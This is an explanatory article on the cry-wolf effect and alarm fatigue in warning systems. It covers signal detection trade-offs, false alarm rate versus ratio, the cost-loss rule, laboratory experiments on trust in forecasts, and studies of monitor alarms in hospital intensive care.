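# The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue in warning systems

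## How warning systems work and the two ways they err

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people believe warnings less, and respond to them less, because earlier warnings proved false. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond slowly or not at all because there are too many alarms to attend to, whether or not they believe them. Both are a concern wherever someone watches for a rare danger and must decide when to warn others, as in weather offices, hospital wards, cockpits and missile-warning centres. A warning system can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and for a given instrument, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

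### The fable and its later meaning

The cry-wolf effect takes its name from a fable by Aesop. In the Library of Congress version, *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a bored shepherd boy shouts "Wolf!" though he has seen none, and laughs at the villagers who drop their work and run to help. A few days later he does it again. When a wolf really attacks, the villagers hear him but stay where they are, and the wolf kills many of the sheep. The stated moral is that nobody believes a liar, even when he tells the truth.

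People now also use the phrase for warnings given in good faith. They may accuse a forecaster of crying wolf if she warns of a flood on decent evidence and the river stays within its banks. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Spartz, 2022), the boy calls out that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come, find nothing, and conclude that his probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. But if the chance is 5%, there will be no wolf 19 times out of 20. Mackie, in the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which wasn't a mistake just because the house never burned.

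Aesop's villagers were right to stop trusting the boy, because he shouted when he was bored and his shouts were poor evidence of a wolf. Spartz's villagers stop trusting a boy whose warnings may have been perfectly good, and they have too little evidence to judge him. Checking whether his 5% was accurate would take something like a hundred such cries, with about five wolves among them.

### The parts of a warning system

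A warning system can be divided into four parts. A detector measures something that tends to accompany the danger, such as smoke in a hallway or pressure in an eye. A threshold sets how strong the evidence must be before the alarm sounds. A message carries the alarm to people, and a responder decides what to do. A household smoke alarm combines the detector, threshold and message in one device. For a hurricane, those three parts involve satellites, forecasters, officials and broadcasters, and the responders are the households along a coast.

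A warning system has four possible outcomes, because the danger is either present or absent and the alarm either sounds or does not. A hit is an alarm followed by the event, a miss is an event without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm without an event. Correct silence, when there is neither an alarm nor an event, is by far the most common outcome for rare dangers, though hardly anyone notices it.

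Responders react to an alarm's silence as well as its sound. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) uses the standard terms "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" for staying at ease when it does not. On the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, but experiments disagree about how separate these effects are.

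### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

The trade-off between misses and false alarms follows from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists then adopted. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with a stylised example about glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. Pressure readings range from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. If the threshold is 30, every diseased eye below it is a miss and every healthy eye above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 20 turns some of the misses into hits but also flags more healthy eyes. At 10, the test would miss no diseased eyes but would flag a large number of healthy ones.

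Their figures for breast-cancer screening, also illustrative, show how many false alarms a lower threshold can add. If radiologists call a woman back whenever they put the chance of cancer above 5%, they catch 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those shares to 95% and 50%. Because far more women are healthy than have cancer, the extra false alarms greatly outnumber the extra cancers found. If 1 woman in 100 has cancer, the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers among 10,000 women and produces 2,970 more false alarms, or 198 for each extra cancer found. The theory describes this tradeoff, but deciding whether it is worthwhile requires judging how much harm a missed cancer and a needless recall each do.

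Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, separate information from criterion (another word for the threshold). Two radiologists with the same training can disagree about the same scan because one is more worried about missing a tumour and the other about an unnecessary operation. As long as the two distributions of readings overlap, no criterion gives all hits and no false alarms. Better information, such as a second kind of scan, can reduce both errors at once. The usual measure of how well a detector discriminates is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two distributions divided by their spread, which does not depend on the threshold.

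Botzer, Meyer and colleagues note in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that users can do little about how well a sensor distinguishes real events from noise, but they can often adjust its threshold, as a cook might do with a smoke alarm before making a stir-fry. False alarms may come from a poor detector or merely from a low threshold. Raising the threshold is quick, but it later leads to more misses.

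### False alarm rate and false alarm ratio

Two measures of false alarms have nearly the same name but different denominators. The false alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which an alarm sounds, while the false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that turn out false. The two can differ greatly for rare dangers, because safe occasions usually far outnumber alarms.

The classic illustration is a set of tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing in March 1884 for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the results:

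| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences |

Seventy-two of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 72%. But he raised those false alarms on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, a false alarm rate of about 2.6%. Both figures are correct, so the same record can be made to look good or bad. Finley preferred overall accuracy, for which he claimed 95.6% to 98.6%, depending on the time and district. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2% while missing all 51 tornadoes.

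Specialists also confuse the two terms. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), which researchers wrote to correct the same mistake in their own earlier article, surveyed papers in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

The false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that prove false, is more useful for understanding the cry-wolf effect because responders experience it directly. They don't keep count of the nights when a siren correctly stayed silent. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is true, but not the underlying hit rate or false alarm rate. Engineers and buyers tend to focus on other measures. Swets and colleagues described purchasers of cockpit warning systems who specified a high hit rate but did not mention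 false alarms.

### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

A detector can have a low false alarm rate but a high false alarm ratio. For example, a detector might sound on 99% of dangerous occasions and 1% of safe ones, with a base rate of 1 dangerous occasion in 10,000. In a million occasions, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds on 1% of the 999,900 safe occasions, which produces 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 alarms in total, 99 are correct, or about 1%.

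The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. For half the alarms in the example to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. When the detector stays silent, it is almost always right, with one error in 989,902 occasions.

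The same arithmetic applies to real devices. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) found that because collisions are so rare, most warnings to drivers would be false, even from sensitive alarms with low false alarm rates. Swets and colleagues describe an extreme case, a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. It had a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and in normal operation it would produce an estimated 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. Those figures imply that roughly one bag in 95 million contains a bomb.

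### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A high false alarm ratio does not by itself make a warning useless. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the usual test, the cost-loss rule, with the case of a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. Let C be the cost of acting, which the governor pays whether or not the storm arrives. Let L be the loss that acting would prevent if it does arrive, with human suffering somehow put into the same units, and let p be the probability of the storm. Acting costs C for certain. Waiting costs L with probability p, which averages out at pL. So acting is the cheaper course when pL is greater than C, that is, when

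p > C / L.

If acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. The break-even point is 99 false alarms for each true one, because responding to all 100 costs 100 and prevents one loss of 100.

The detector from the previous example falls almost exactly on this line. Responding to all 10,098 alarms costs 10,098 and prevents 99 losses worth 9,900 in total, so people would do very slightly better to ignore it. If each loss were 200 instead of 100, responding would prevent losses of 19,800, nearly twice what it costs. The false alarm ratio is 99% in both cases, so the ratio alone is not enough to judge whether a system sounds too often. CAWCR gives fog at airports as an example of a rare event that forecasters may be right to over-forecast deliberately, because a miss is so expensive.

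Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to the fable, with a boy who reports his honest estimate. Responding to an alarm takes six villagers an hour each, at $10 an hour, and a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, so C/L is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, though the actual share would be lower because some would rest on much stronger evidence. Roulston and Smith call this share a false alarm rate, but by their own formula it is the false alarm ratio. If every probability from 0 to 1 came up equally often, 45% of his alarms would be false. The villagers in the story stopped responding when around 67% had been false, which at these prices may have been too soon. Spartz's boy would warn at 5% because he was thinking of people dying, but that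 probability would be too low to justify a response if only three sheep were at risk.

The example also shows that a yes-or-no alarm conceals a guess, made by whoever sets the threshold, about the costs and losses of everyone who will hear it. These differ between a household with a car and relatives inland and a hospital with patients on ventilators. Roulston and Smith therefore favour giving people the probability and letting them apply their own threshold. The rule is also limited because it treats each warning as if it were the only one. If a false alarm today makes people slower to respond next year, the rule should count that harm too.

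### Lost belief and lost attention

People may ignore an alarm because they no longer believe it or because they can no longer attend to it. The two look the same from outside, and writers often conflate them. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, describes "warning fatigue" as having become conventional wisdom and discusses it along with the cry-wolf effect. But either problem can occur without the other. People may disbelieve a siren that sounds once in five years, which is too rarely to tire anyone. A nurse may believe every monitor on the ward and still be unable to answer them all.

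Aviation has had problems with both belief and attention. Swets and colleagues report that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly, which depends largely on whether pilots still believe the alarms. They also report that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they seriously distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Both true and false alarms can distract people in this way.

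The remedies for lost belief are alarms that are more often true, an honest explanation of why the last alarm came to nothing, or a way to check alarms. In laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues, letting participants check alarms against other data sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect, though adding another task to their workload altered that result. The remedies for lost attention are fewer alarms, including fewer true ones that require no action, or more people to answer them. Remedies for disbelief can make overload worse, because every explanation and check takes up attention that is already short. Raising the alarm threshold usually helps with both problems, but it causes more misses.

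## The cry-wolf effect: losing belief after false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the fable's lesson in the laboratory, and later researchers cite his book *Cry Wolf* (1984) for what he called the false alarm effect. He hypothesized that every false alarm, honest or deliberate, weakens people's defences against the next danger only because they remember the alarm.

In Breznitz's experiments, participants waited for an electric shock, the experimenter cancelled it, and a second threat followed. This let Breznitz see how a false alarm changed their reaction. He had already used heart rate as a measure of fear. In a 1971 experiment, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. They describe fear during such a wait as U-shaped, rising when the threat is announced and again as the shock approaches.

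Later experiments in *Cry Wolf* let participants protect themselves. In one version they had three minutes to act, spread over Warnings A, B and C, and most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz then put people under time pressure, to see whether false alarms could affect fear and protective behaviour separately. In other chapters he varies the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and in one he tries to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms. Manzey and colleagues count the book among the studies in which people who had experienced many false alarms responded slowly or stopped responding. Breznitz's participants faced a threat they could fear, whereas most later experiments use points or small sums of money and measure choices instead of fear.

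### Matching responses to reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), whose work Manzey and colleagues summarise, gave participants alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit called probability matching. Only about 10% answered all the alarms at 75% or none at 25%. This all-or-nothing strategy is right 75% of the time in both cases, and it is the best choice when people can't tell true alarms from false ones and a needless response is as bad as a missed danger.

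Matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability lowers accuracy. If alarms are true three-quarters of the time, someone who answers a random three-quarters of them responds correctly to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while someone who answers them all responds correctly to 75%. Matching isn't justified even when one type of error is worse than the other, because under the cost-loss rule, alarms that are equally likely to be true deserve the same response.

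Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of reliability in the first of their four experiments. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students did arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers as faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Before the main trials, everyone practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's actual record, so they knew how reliable it was.

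When at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students answered nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them. Averaging students with quite different strategies produced response rates that looked like probability matching. Most of the students who mixed their responses answered more alarms than matching would predict.

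The 16 participants who ignored almost every alarm had good reason to. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so answering an alarm that was probably false was likely to lose points, and ignoring it left more time for the arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues accept that a cry-wolf effect can be rational under such conditions, though it does not serve safety. In a real plant, a missed fault could do far more harm than a needless check.

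### Checking instead of ignoring

In the second experiment, 80 new students could check the raw data behind an alarm. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic, but it always showed whether the alarm was true. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. No student ignored as many as 90% of the alarms, even when 90% were false, and only two students in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than half. In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and just three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

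The students treated equal risks differently. When 90% of alarms were true, many responded without checking and accepted a 10% chance of being wrong. When 90% were false, ignoring an alarm carried the same chance of error and the same penalty, but students checked almost every one. They seem to have minded missing a fault more than the points gave them reason to. The checking reduced how much arithmetic they completed. Students with unreliable alarms finished about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

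### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2004) argued that false alarms mostly do not affect how people behave when no alarm sounds, because compliance (responding to alarms) and reliance (trusting silence) are independent. Manzey and colleagues report that an experiment by Dixon and Wickens (2006) supported this argument, while a later one by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both. The first experiment by Manzey's group supported Meyer. Students whose system was nearly always right when silent continued to rely on its silence, whether 10% or 50% of its alarms were true. In the group's second experiment, a drop from 98% to 93% in how often silence was correct made students check noticeably more often when no alarm had sounded, so a few misses may reduce reliance faster than false alarms reduce compliance.

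*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on both kinds of forecast error. The researchers recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to play ten "seasons" online. In each season, players held 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the climate turned extreme and they had no protection. They saw a forecast, which included a warning whenever the stated probability of an extreme season was 60% or more, and then named the most they would pay for protection. One group had accurate forecasts, another had forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and a third had forecasts that often understated it. Players did not know which kind they had. In the tenth season all three groups received accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared how much each group would pay.

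| Forecasts in seasons 1 to 9 | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to misses | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms lowered the amount people offered to pay after a warning but had no effect when there was no warning, as Meyer's account predicts. Misses raised offers with or without a warning, which fits the account less well. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected misses to make people trust warnings less. They suggest that players concluded the forecast was too low overall and corrected for it. The cry-wolf effect was statistically clear but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation.

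### The road-salting experiment

The best-known controlled test with weather warnings comes from LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives a fuller account. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting cost $5,000 if it froze, so by the cost-loss rule salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze exceeded 20%. Each night the students saw a temperature forecast, and all but a control group also saw a computer aid's advice on whether to salt.

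Some students had an aid that advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%; for others the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of those with an aid also saw the probability itself. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc analysed 354 students after excluding some who had not taken the task seriously or had salted every night. He uses "false alarm rate" for the share of salting advice that proved needless, but the correct term is "false alarm ratio".

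| Aid's threshold | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always following it | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than students who never saw it.

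Trust fell as false alarms rose. The 10% threshold produced nine more false alarms than the 20% threshold, and trust was 0.3 points lower, about a third of a standard deviation. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Compliance, which did not simply follow trust, was highest at the middle thresholds and lowest at 40%, where the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

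The students' trust ratings were a poor guide to which aid to follow. They rated the 40% aid highest and the 10% aid lowest, though obeying the 40% aid would have cost $15,000 more than obeying the 20% aid, and obeying the 10% aid only $1,000 more. Misses were rare, but each cost much more than one of the frequent false alarms. The ratings seem to have reflected how often an aid was wrong more than what its mistakes cost.

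Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters might win back compliance by raising their threshold a little. LeClerc tested this by comparing the 20% and 30% aids among students who did not see probabilities, and found no significant difference in trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But he could test only a narrow range, since even quadrupling the threshold lowered the false alarm ratio only from 68% to 53%. Misses also rose, so the experiment can't show what fewer false alarms would do if misses stayed the same.

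Adding the probability worked better. Across all thresholds, it raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and compliance from 1.06 to 1.12. It also improved decisions. LeClerc scored these by expected cost, so that luck with the weather did not affect the results. The expected cost was $1,084 a night for students without an aid, $1,052 for those given advice alone, and $1,002 for those given advice with a probability. Salting exactly when the chance was 20% or more would have averaged $920.

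### Advice or probabilities

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared the two kinds of forecast. Over 100 rounds, students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed each round and averaged 50%. A player who knew only this average would do best to take the risk when the cost was 75 and to pay when it was 25. Bolton and Katok call this default choice the status quo action and the alternative the siren action. A forecast is most useful when it leads the player to take the siren action.

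When the siren action was the right one, players who saw probabilities took it 88% of the time at the high cost and 94% at the low cost, compared with 62% and 68% for players who saw only a recommendation. Recommendations were better at keeping players on the default course, with 86% and 87% compliance compared with 81% and 78% for probabilities. Showing players both preserved most of the advantage of each.

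The difference grew with experience. The more often forecasts had been wrong, the less willing players were to take the siren action, and in the statistical model this decline was more than 50% steeper when they had seen bare recommendations. Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast as a false alarm, including an all-clear followed by a loss, so the result reflects forecast errors in general. They attribute the steeper decline to the fact that a bare recommendation implies more certainty than the forecast has, which becomes apparent with each error. "Take the cost" looks wrong when no loss follows, whereas a forecast of an 80% chance of loss allows for that outcome.

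Explaining a recommendation didn't substitute for giving the probability. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how the recommendation followed from the cost, the loss and the probability, and found little evidence that this helped. In an earlier road-salting experiment by LeClerc, students trusted the aid no more after hearing how it worked. Explaining why a particular alarm was false may help, however. LeClerc cites a study by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) that linked drivers' tolerance of false alarms to their ability to recognise the cause.

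In the seasonal-forecast game, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also found that the stated probability generally affected players' offers more than past errors did. Even players with a history of false alarms offered more when the stated probability was higher. After many misses, though, players who received a warning paid less attention to the probability and offered a lot even when it was fairly low.

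### How far three false alarms should lower trust

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is simply learning. Imagine a listener who thinks a new source is equally likely to be a good one, whose alarms are true 50% of the time, or a poor one, whose alarms are true 5% of the time. A good source gives a false alarm with probability 0.5 and a poor one with probability 0.95, so each false alarm is some evidence that the source is poor. After n false alarms in a row, Bayes' theorem puts the probability that the source is good at

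0.5ⁿ / (0.5ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ).

| False alarms so far | Chance that the source is good | Chance that the next alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 22% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 13% | 10.7% |

After three false alarms, the listener should think the next alarm about 40% as likely to be true as the first. It still deserves some attention, because even a poor source is right one time in twenty. If the fourth alarm is true, the listener should regain trust in the source. A true alarm is ten times as likely from a good source as from a poor one, so the chance that the source is good rises to 59%, higher than at the start.

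The listener's initial trust in the source matters a great deal. A listener who was 95% sure that the source was good would still be 73% sure after three false alarms, and would give the next alarm a 38% chance of being true. Whether to respond also depends on the cost of acting. If acting costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, as in the road-salting game, the listener in the table should stop responding after the second false alarm. If it costs a hundredth, the listener should keep responding however many false alarms there are, because the chance that the next alarm is true never falls below 5%.

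By this standard, people in the experiments erred in both directions. The students in the simulated chemical plant already knew how reliable their alarms were, so they had nothing to learn from more false alarms. The payoffs favored ignoring unreliable alarms, as some students did, so those who answered some of them were responding too much.

LeClerc's earlier experiment looks more like overreaction. Its aid advised salting whenever the chance of a freeze was above 17%, and about 40% of its salting advice proved right, yet students stopped following it after only three nights on average. An aid with that record will give three false alarms in a row about one time in five, so three nights are weak evidence against it. The students also had a temperature forecast, so some of their departures from the advice may have been sensible, but giving up that early would be justified only if they had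 strongly doubted the aid from the start.

The players in the seasonal-forecast game erred the other way, reacting too little to false alarms. By design, an extreme season followed about 72% of warnings in the accurate group and about 43% in the group prone to false alarms. A player who knew these percentages and cared only about the average payoff would have offered about 360 points after a typical warning in the accurate group and about 217 in the other. The actual averages were 330 and 305. Players couldn't learn the percentages exactly in nine seasons, so we shouldn't expect the full difference of more than 140 points, but the actual difference of 25 is a small part of it.

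Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also found that false alarms in the first three seasons lowered final offers about as much as those in the last three. They take this to mean that lost trust does not return. However, the result fits equally well with people applying Bayes' theorem to a source whose quality never changes, since they would give early and late errors the same weight. LeClerc's evidence for lasting damage is stronger because the forecasts in his study did improve. He gave students a run of inaccurate forecasts followed by a run of better ones, and their trust did not recover.

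### From the laboratory to rare disasters

In these games the danger came often, with a freeze on 18 of 60 nights or an extreme season half the time, and players soon learned whether each warning had been right. A household below a dam may hear a few sirens in a lifetime and never see a flood. It has no true alarms to compare with the false ones, so its judgement depends largely on what it first took the siren to mean.

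If residents understand that a flood follows only one siren in 100, they learn almost nothing about the siren's reliability from three false alarms. The chance of three in a row is 97% with such a siren and 100% with a worthless one, so someone undecided between the two would go from 50% confidence in the siren to about 49%. But if residents took the siren to mean that a flood was 90% certain, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be one in 1,000, and they would be right to conclude that the siren was less reliable than they had thought. A fall in trust as large as those in the laboratory could therefore be reasonable or excessive, depending on how much certainty the warning had conveyed.

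The stakes in the experiments were also lower than in a real emergency. Players risked a few dollars or pounds, and in the road-salting experiments the loss was only five or six times the cost of avoiding it. When the loss is a hundred times the cost, ignoring the alarm makes sense only after belief has fallen a long way, so people may keep responding to warnings they half disbelieve. The experiments could therefore exaggerate how much false alarms change behaviour in a real emergency.

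Stating probabilities may help less with rare dangers than it did in the games. LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was between about 17% and 23%, where salting was only just worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because a one-in-five chance sounded too low to bother with. The probabilities in forecasts of rare disasters are often much lower. LeClerc suggested telling people how many times more likely than usual the event is, though he noted that in medicine such figures can make people overcautious.

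Residents of Carnation, a town in Washington State below a dam, have lived through several false alarms. The first siren sounded for more than 40 minutes after a crew working on the system set it off by accident. One woman stood in her driveway expecting to drown, according to Nautilus's *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. In the same article, the mayor says he has driven to the evacuation site each time the siren has sounded since, and nobody has followed him. One resident says she would now wait and try to check whether the alarm was real. Manzey's students did much the same when they had the chance, but checking took them only eight seconds of arithmetic. If the dam had failed, checking would use up time she needed to reach high ground.

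The case is an anecdote, and there was no comparison town where the siren had never failed. Weather agencies acted on the cry-wolf hypothesis before anyone had tested it in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. Bushfire CRC reports that in 2010 the US National Weather Service was already trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make communities complacent. Field studies of tornado and hurricane warnings cover real dangers but can't assign false alarms at random, and their results so far are mixed.

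## Alarm fatigue: losing attention under too many alarms in hospitals

Sirens and weather warnings are rare enough for people to think about each one, but an intensive care nurse with two patients may hear an alarm about every four minutes. Hospitals are a good place to study alarm fatigue because monitors log every alarm and cameras can record how long staff take to come.

### How a bedside monitor raises alarms

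A bedside monitor tracks the heartbeat through chest electrodes, which produce an electrocardiogram (ECG), and blood oxygen through a skin sensor. It may also measure breathing and blood pressure. An alarm sounds when a measurement stays beyond a set limit for a few seconds, when the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a loose sensor interrupts the signal. Ordinary movement causes many false alarms. For example, a patient brushing his teeth can shake the electrodes enough to make the ECG look like a deadly rhythm. The most serious alarms keep sounding until someone silences them.

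Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco university hospital during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed.

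Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the full ECG and any other readings that could show whether an alarm was true. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. This figure is a false alarm ratio, although Drew and colleagues call it a false positive rate.

| Type of alarm | Alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat (asystole) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
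| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause in heartbeat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 97% |

A single patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. Even if all of them were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The first patient's heartbeat was faint in six of the seven ECG leads, which are different electrical views of the heart, but clear enough in the seventh for software to detect. Other patients had similar trouble. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. Only 9% of all false alarms occurred with a poor signal, so fresh electrodes would not have prevented most of them.

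Many true alarms required no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly, but guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it causes symptoms or lasts at least 30 seconds. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found that only 12 of the remaining 168 true alarms were for episodes that lasted that long. Another patient had a persistent rhythm disorder and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute. Nobody had raised the alarm limit above 130, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

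### What "80% to 99%" counts

Writers on hospital safety often repeat that 80% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) applies this range to ECG monitors and cites four works for it. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) applies it to hospital alarms in general. According to *Two Resources on Alarm Safety* (Power, 2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, says that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) gives a range of 86% to 99.5% and calls all of those alarms false.

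The studies behind such figures counted different things. In an early study, published by Lawless in 1994, staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days. According to Fernandes and colleagues, 68% were false, staff had set off another 26% while handling the patient, and 5% led to a change in treatment. The 94% that Lawless considered unimportant includes the alarms set off by staff as well as the false ones.

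In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's state, and actionable if it was valid and led to an intervention or a consultation, or should have. In the intensive care unit of a children's hospital, 76% of alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On a general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable.

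The non-actionable shares, 87% and 99%, fall within the well-known range, while the shares of alarms that were actually wrong were 24% and 61%. Drew's 88.8% also falls within the range, but it is the share of false alarms among six rhythm alarms, not among all the alarms in a unit. Bonafide and colleagues cite work on adult intensive care that falls outside the range, with an irrelevant share of just over 70%.

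Better sensors and software can remove alarms caused by incorrect readings. To prevent alarms for real but harmless dips in oxygen, hospitals have to change the alarm limit or add a delay.

### Whether more alarms slow the response

Bonafide and colleagues noted that there was little evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, despite the attention it had received. They mounted up to six cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present, they timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in. They compared this delay with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

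| Unit and recent non-actionable alarms | Modelled response (minutes) | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. In the observed ward times, the slowdown was in the slowest quarter of responses, which took close to an hour or more after the most alarms. After the same heavy exposure, nurses answered half of new alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after the fewest alarms. The groups with the heaviest exposure were small, at 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the sample was too small to adjust for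 how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was.

Bonafide's group later ran a larger study that did adjust for several such differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit. The children's monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which only 50, or about one in 235, were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how fast nurses came, but several other factors did.

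| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | They had not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

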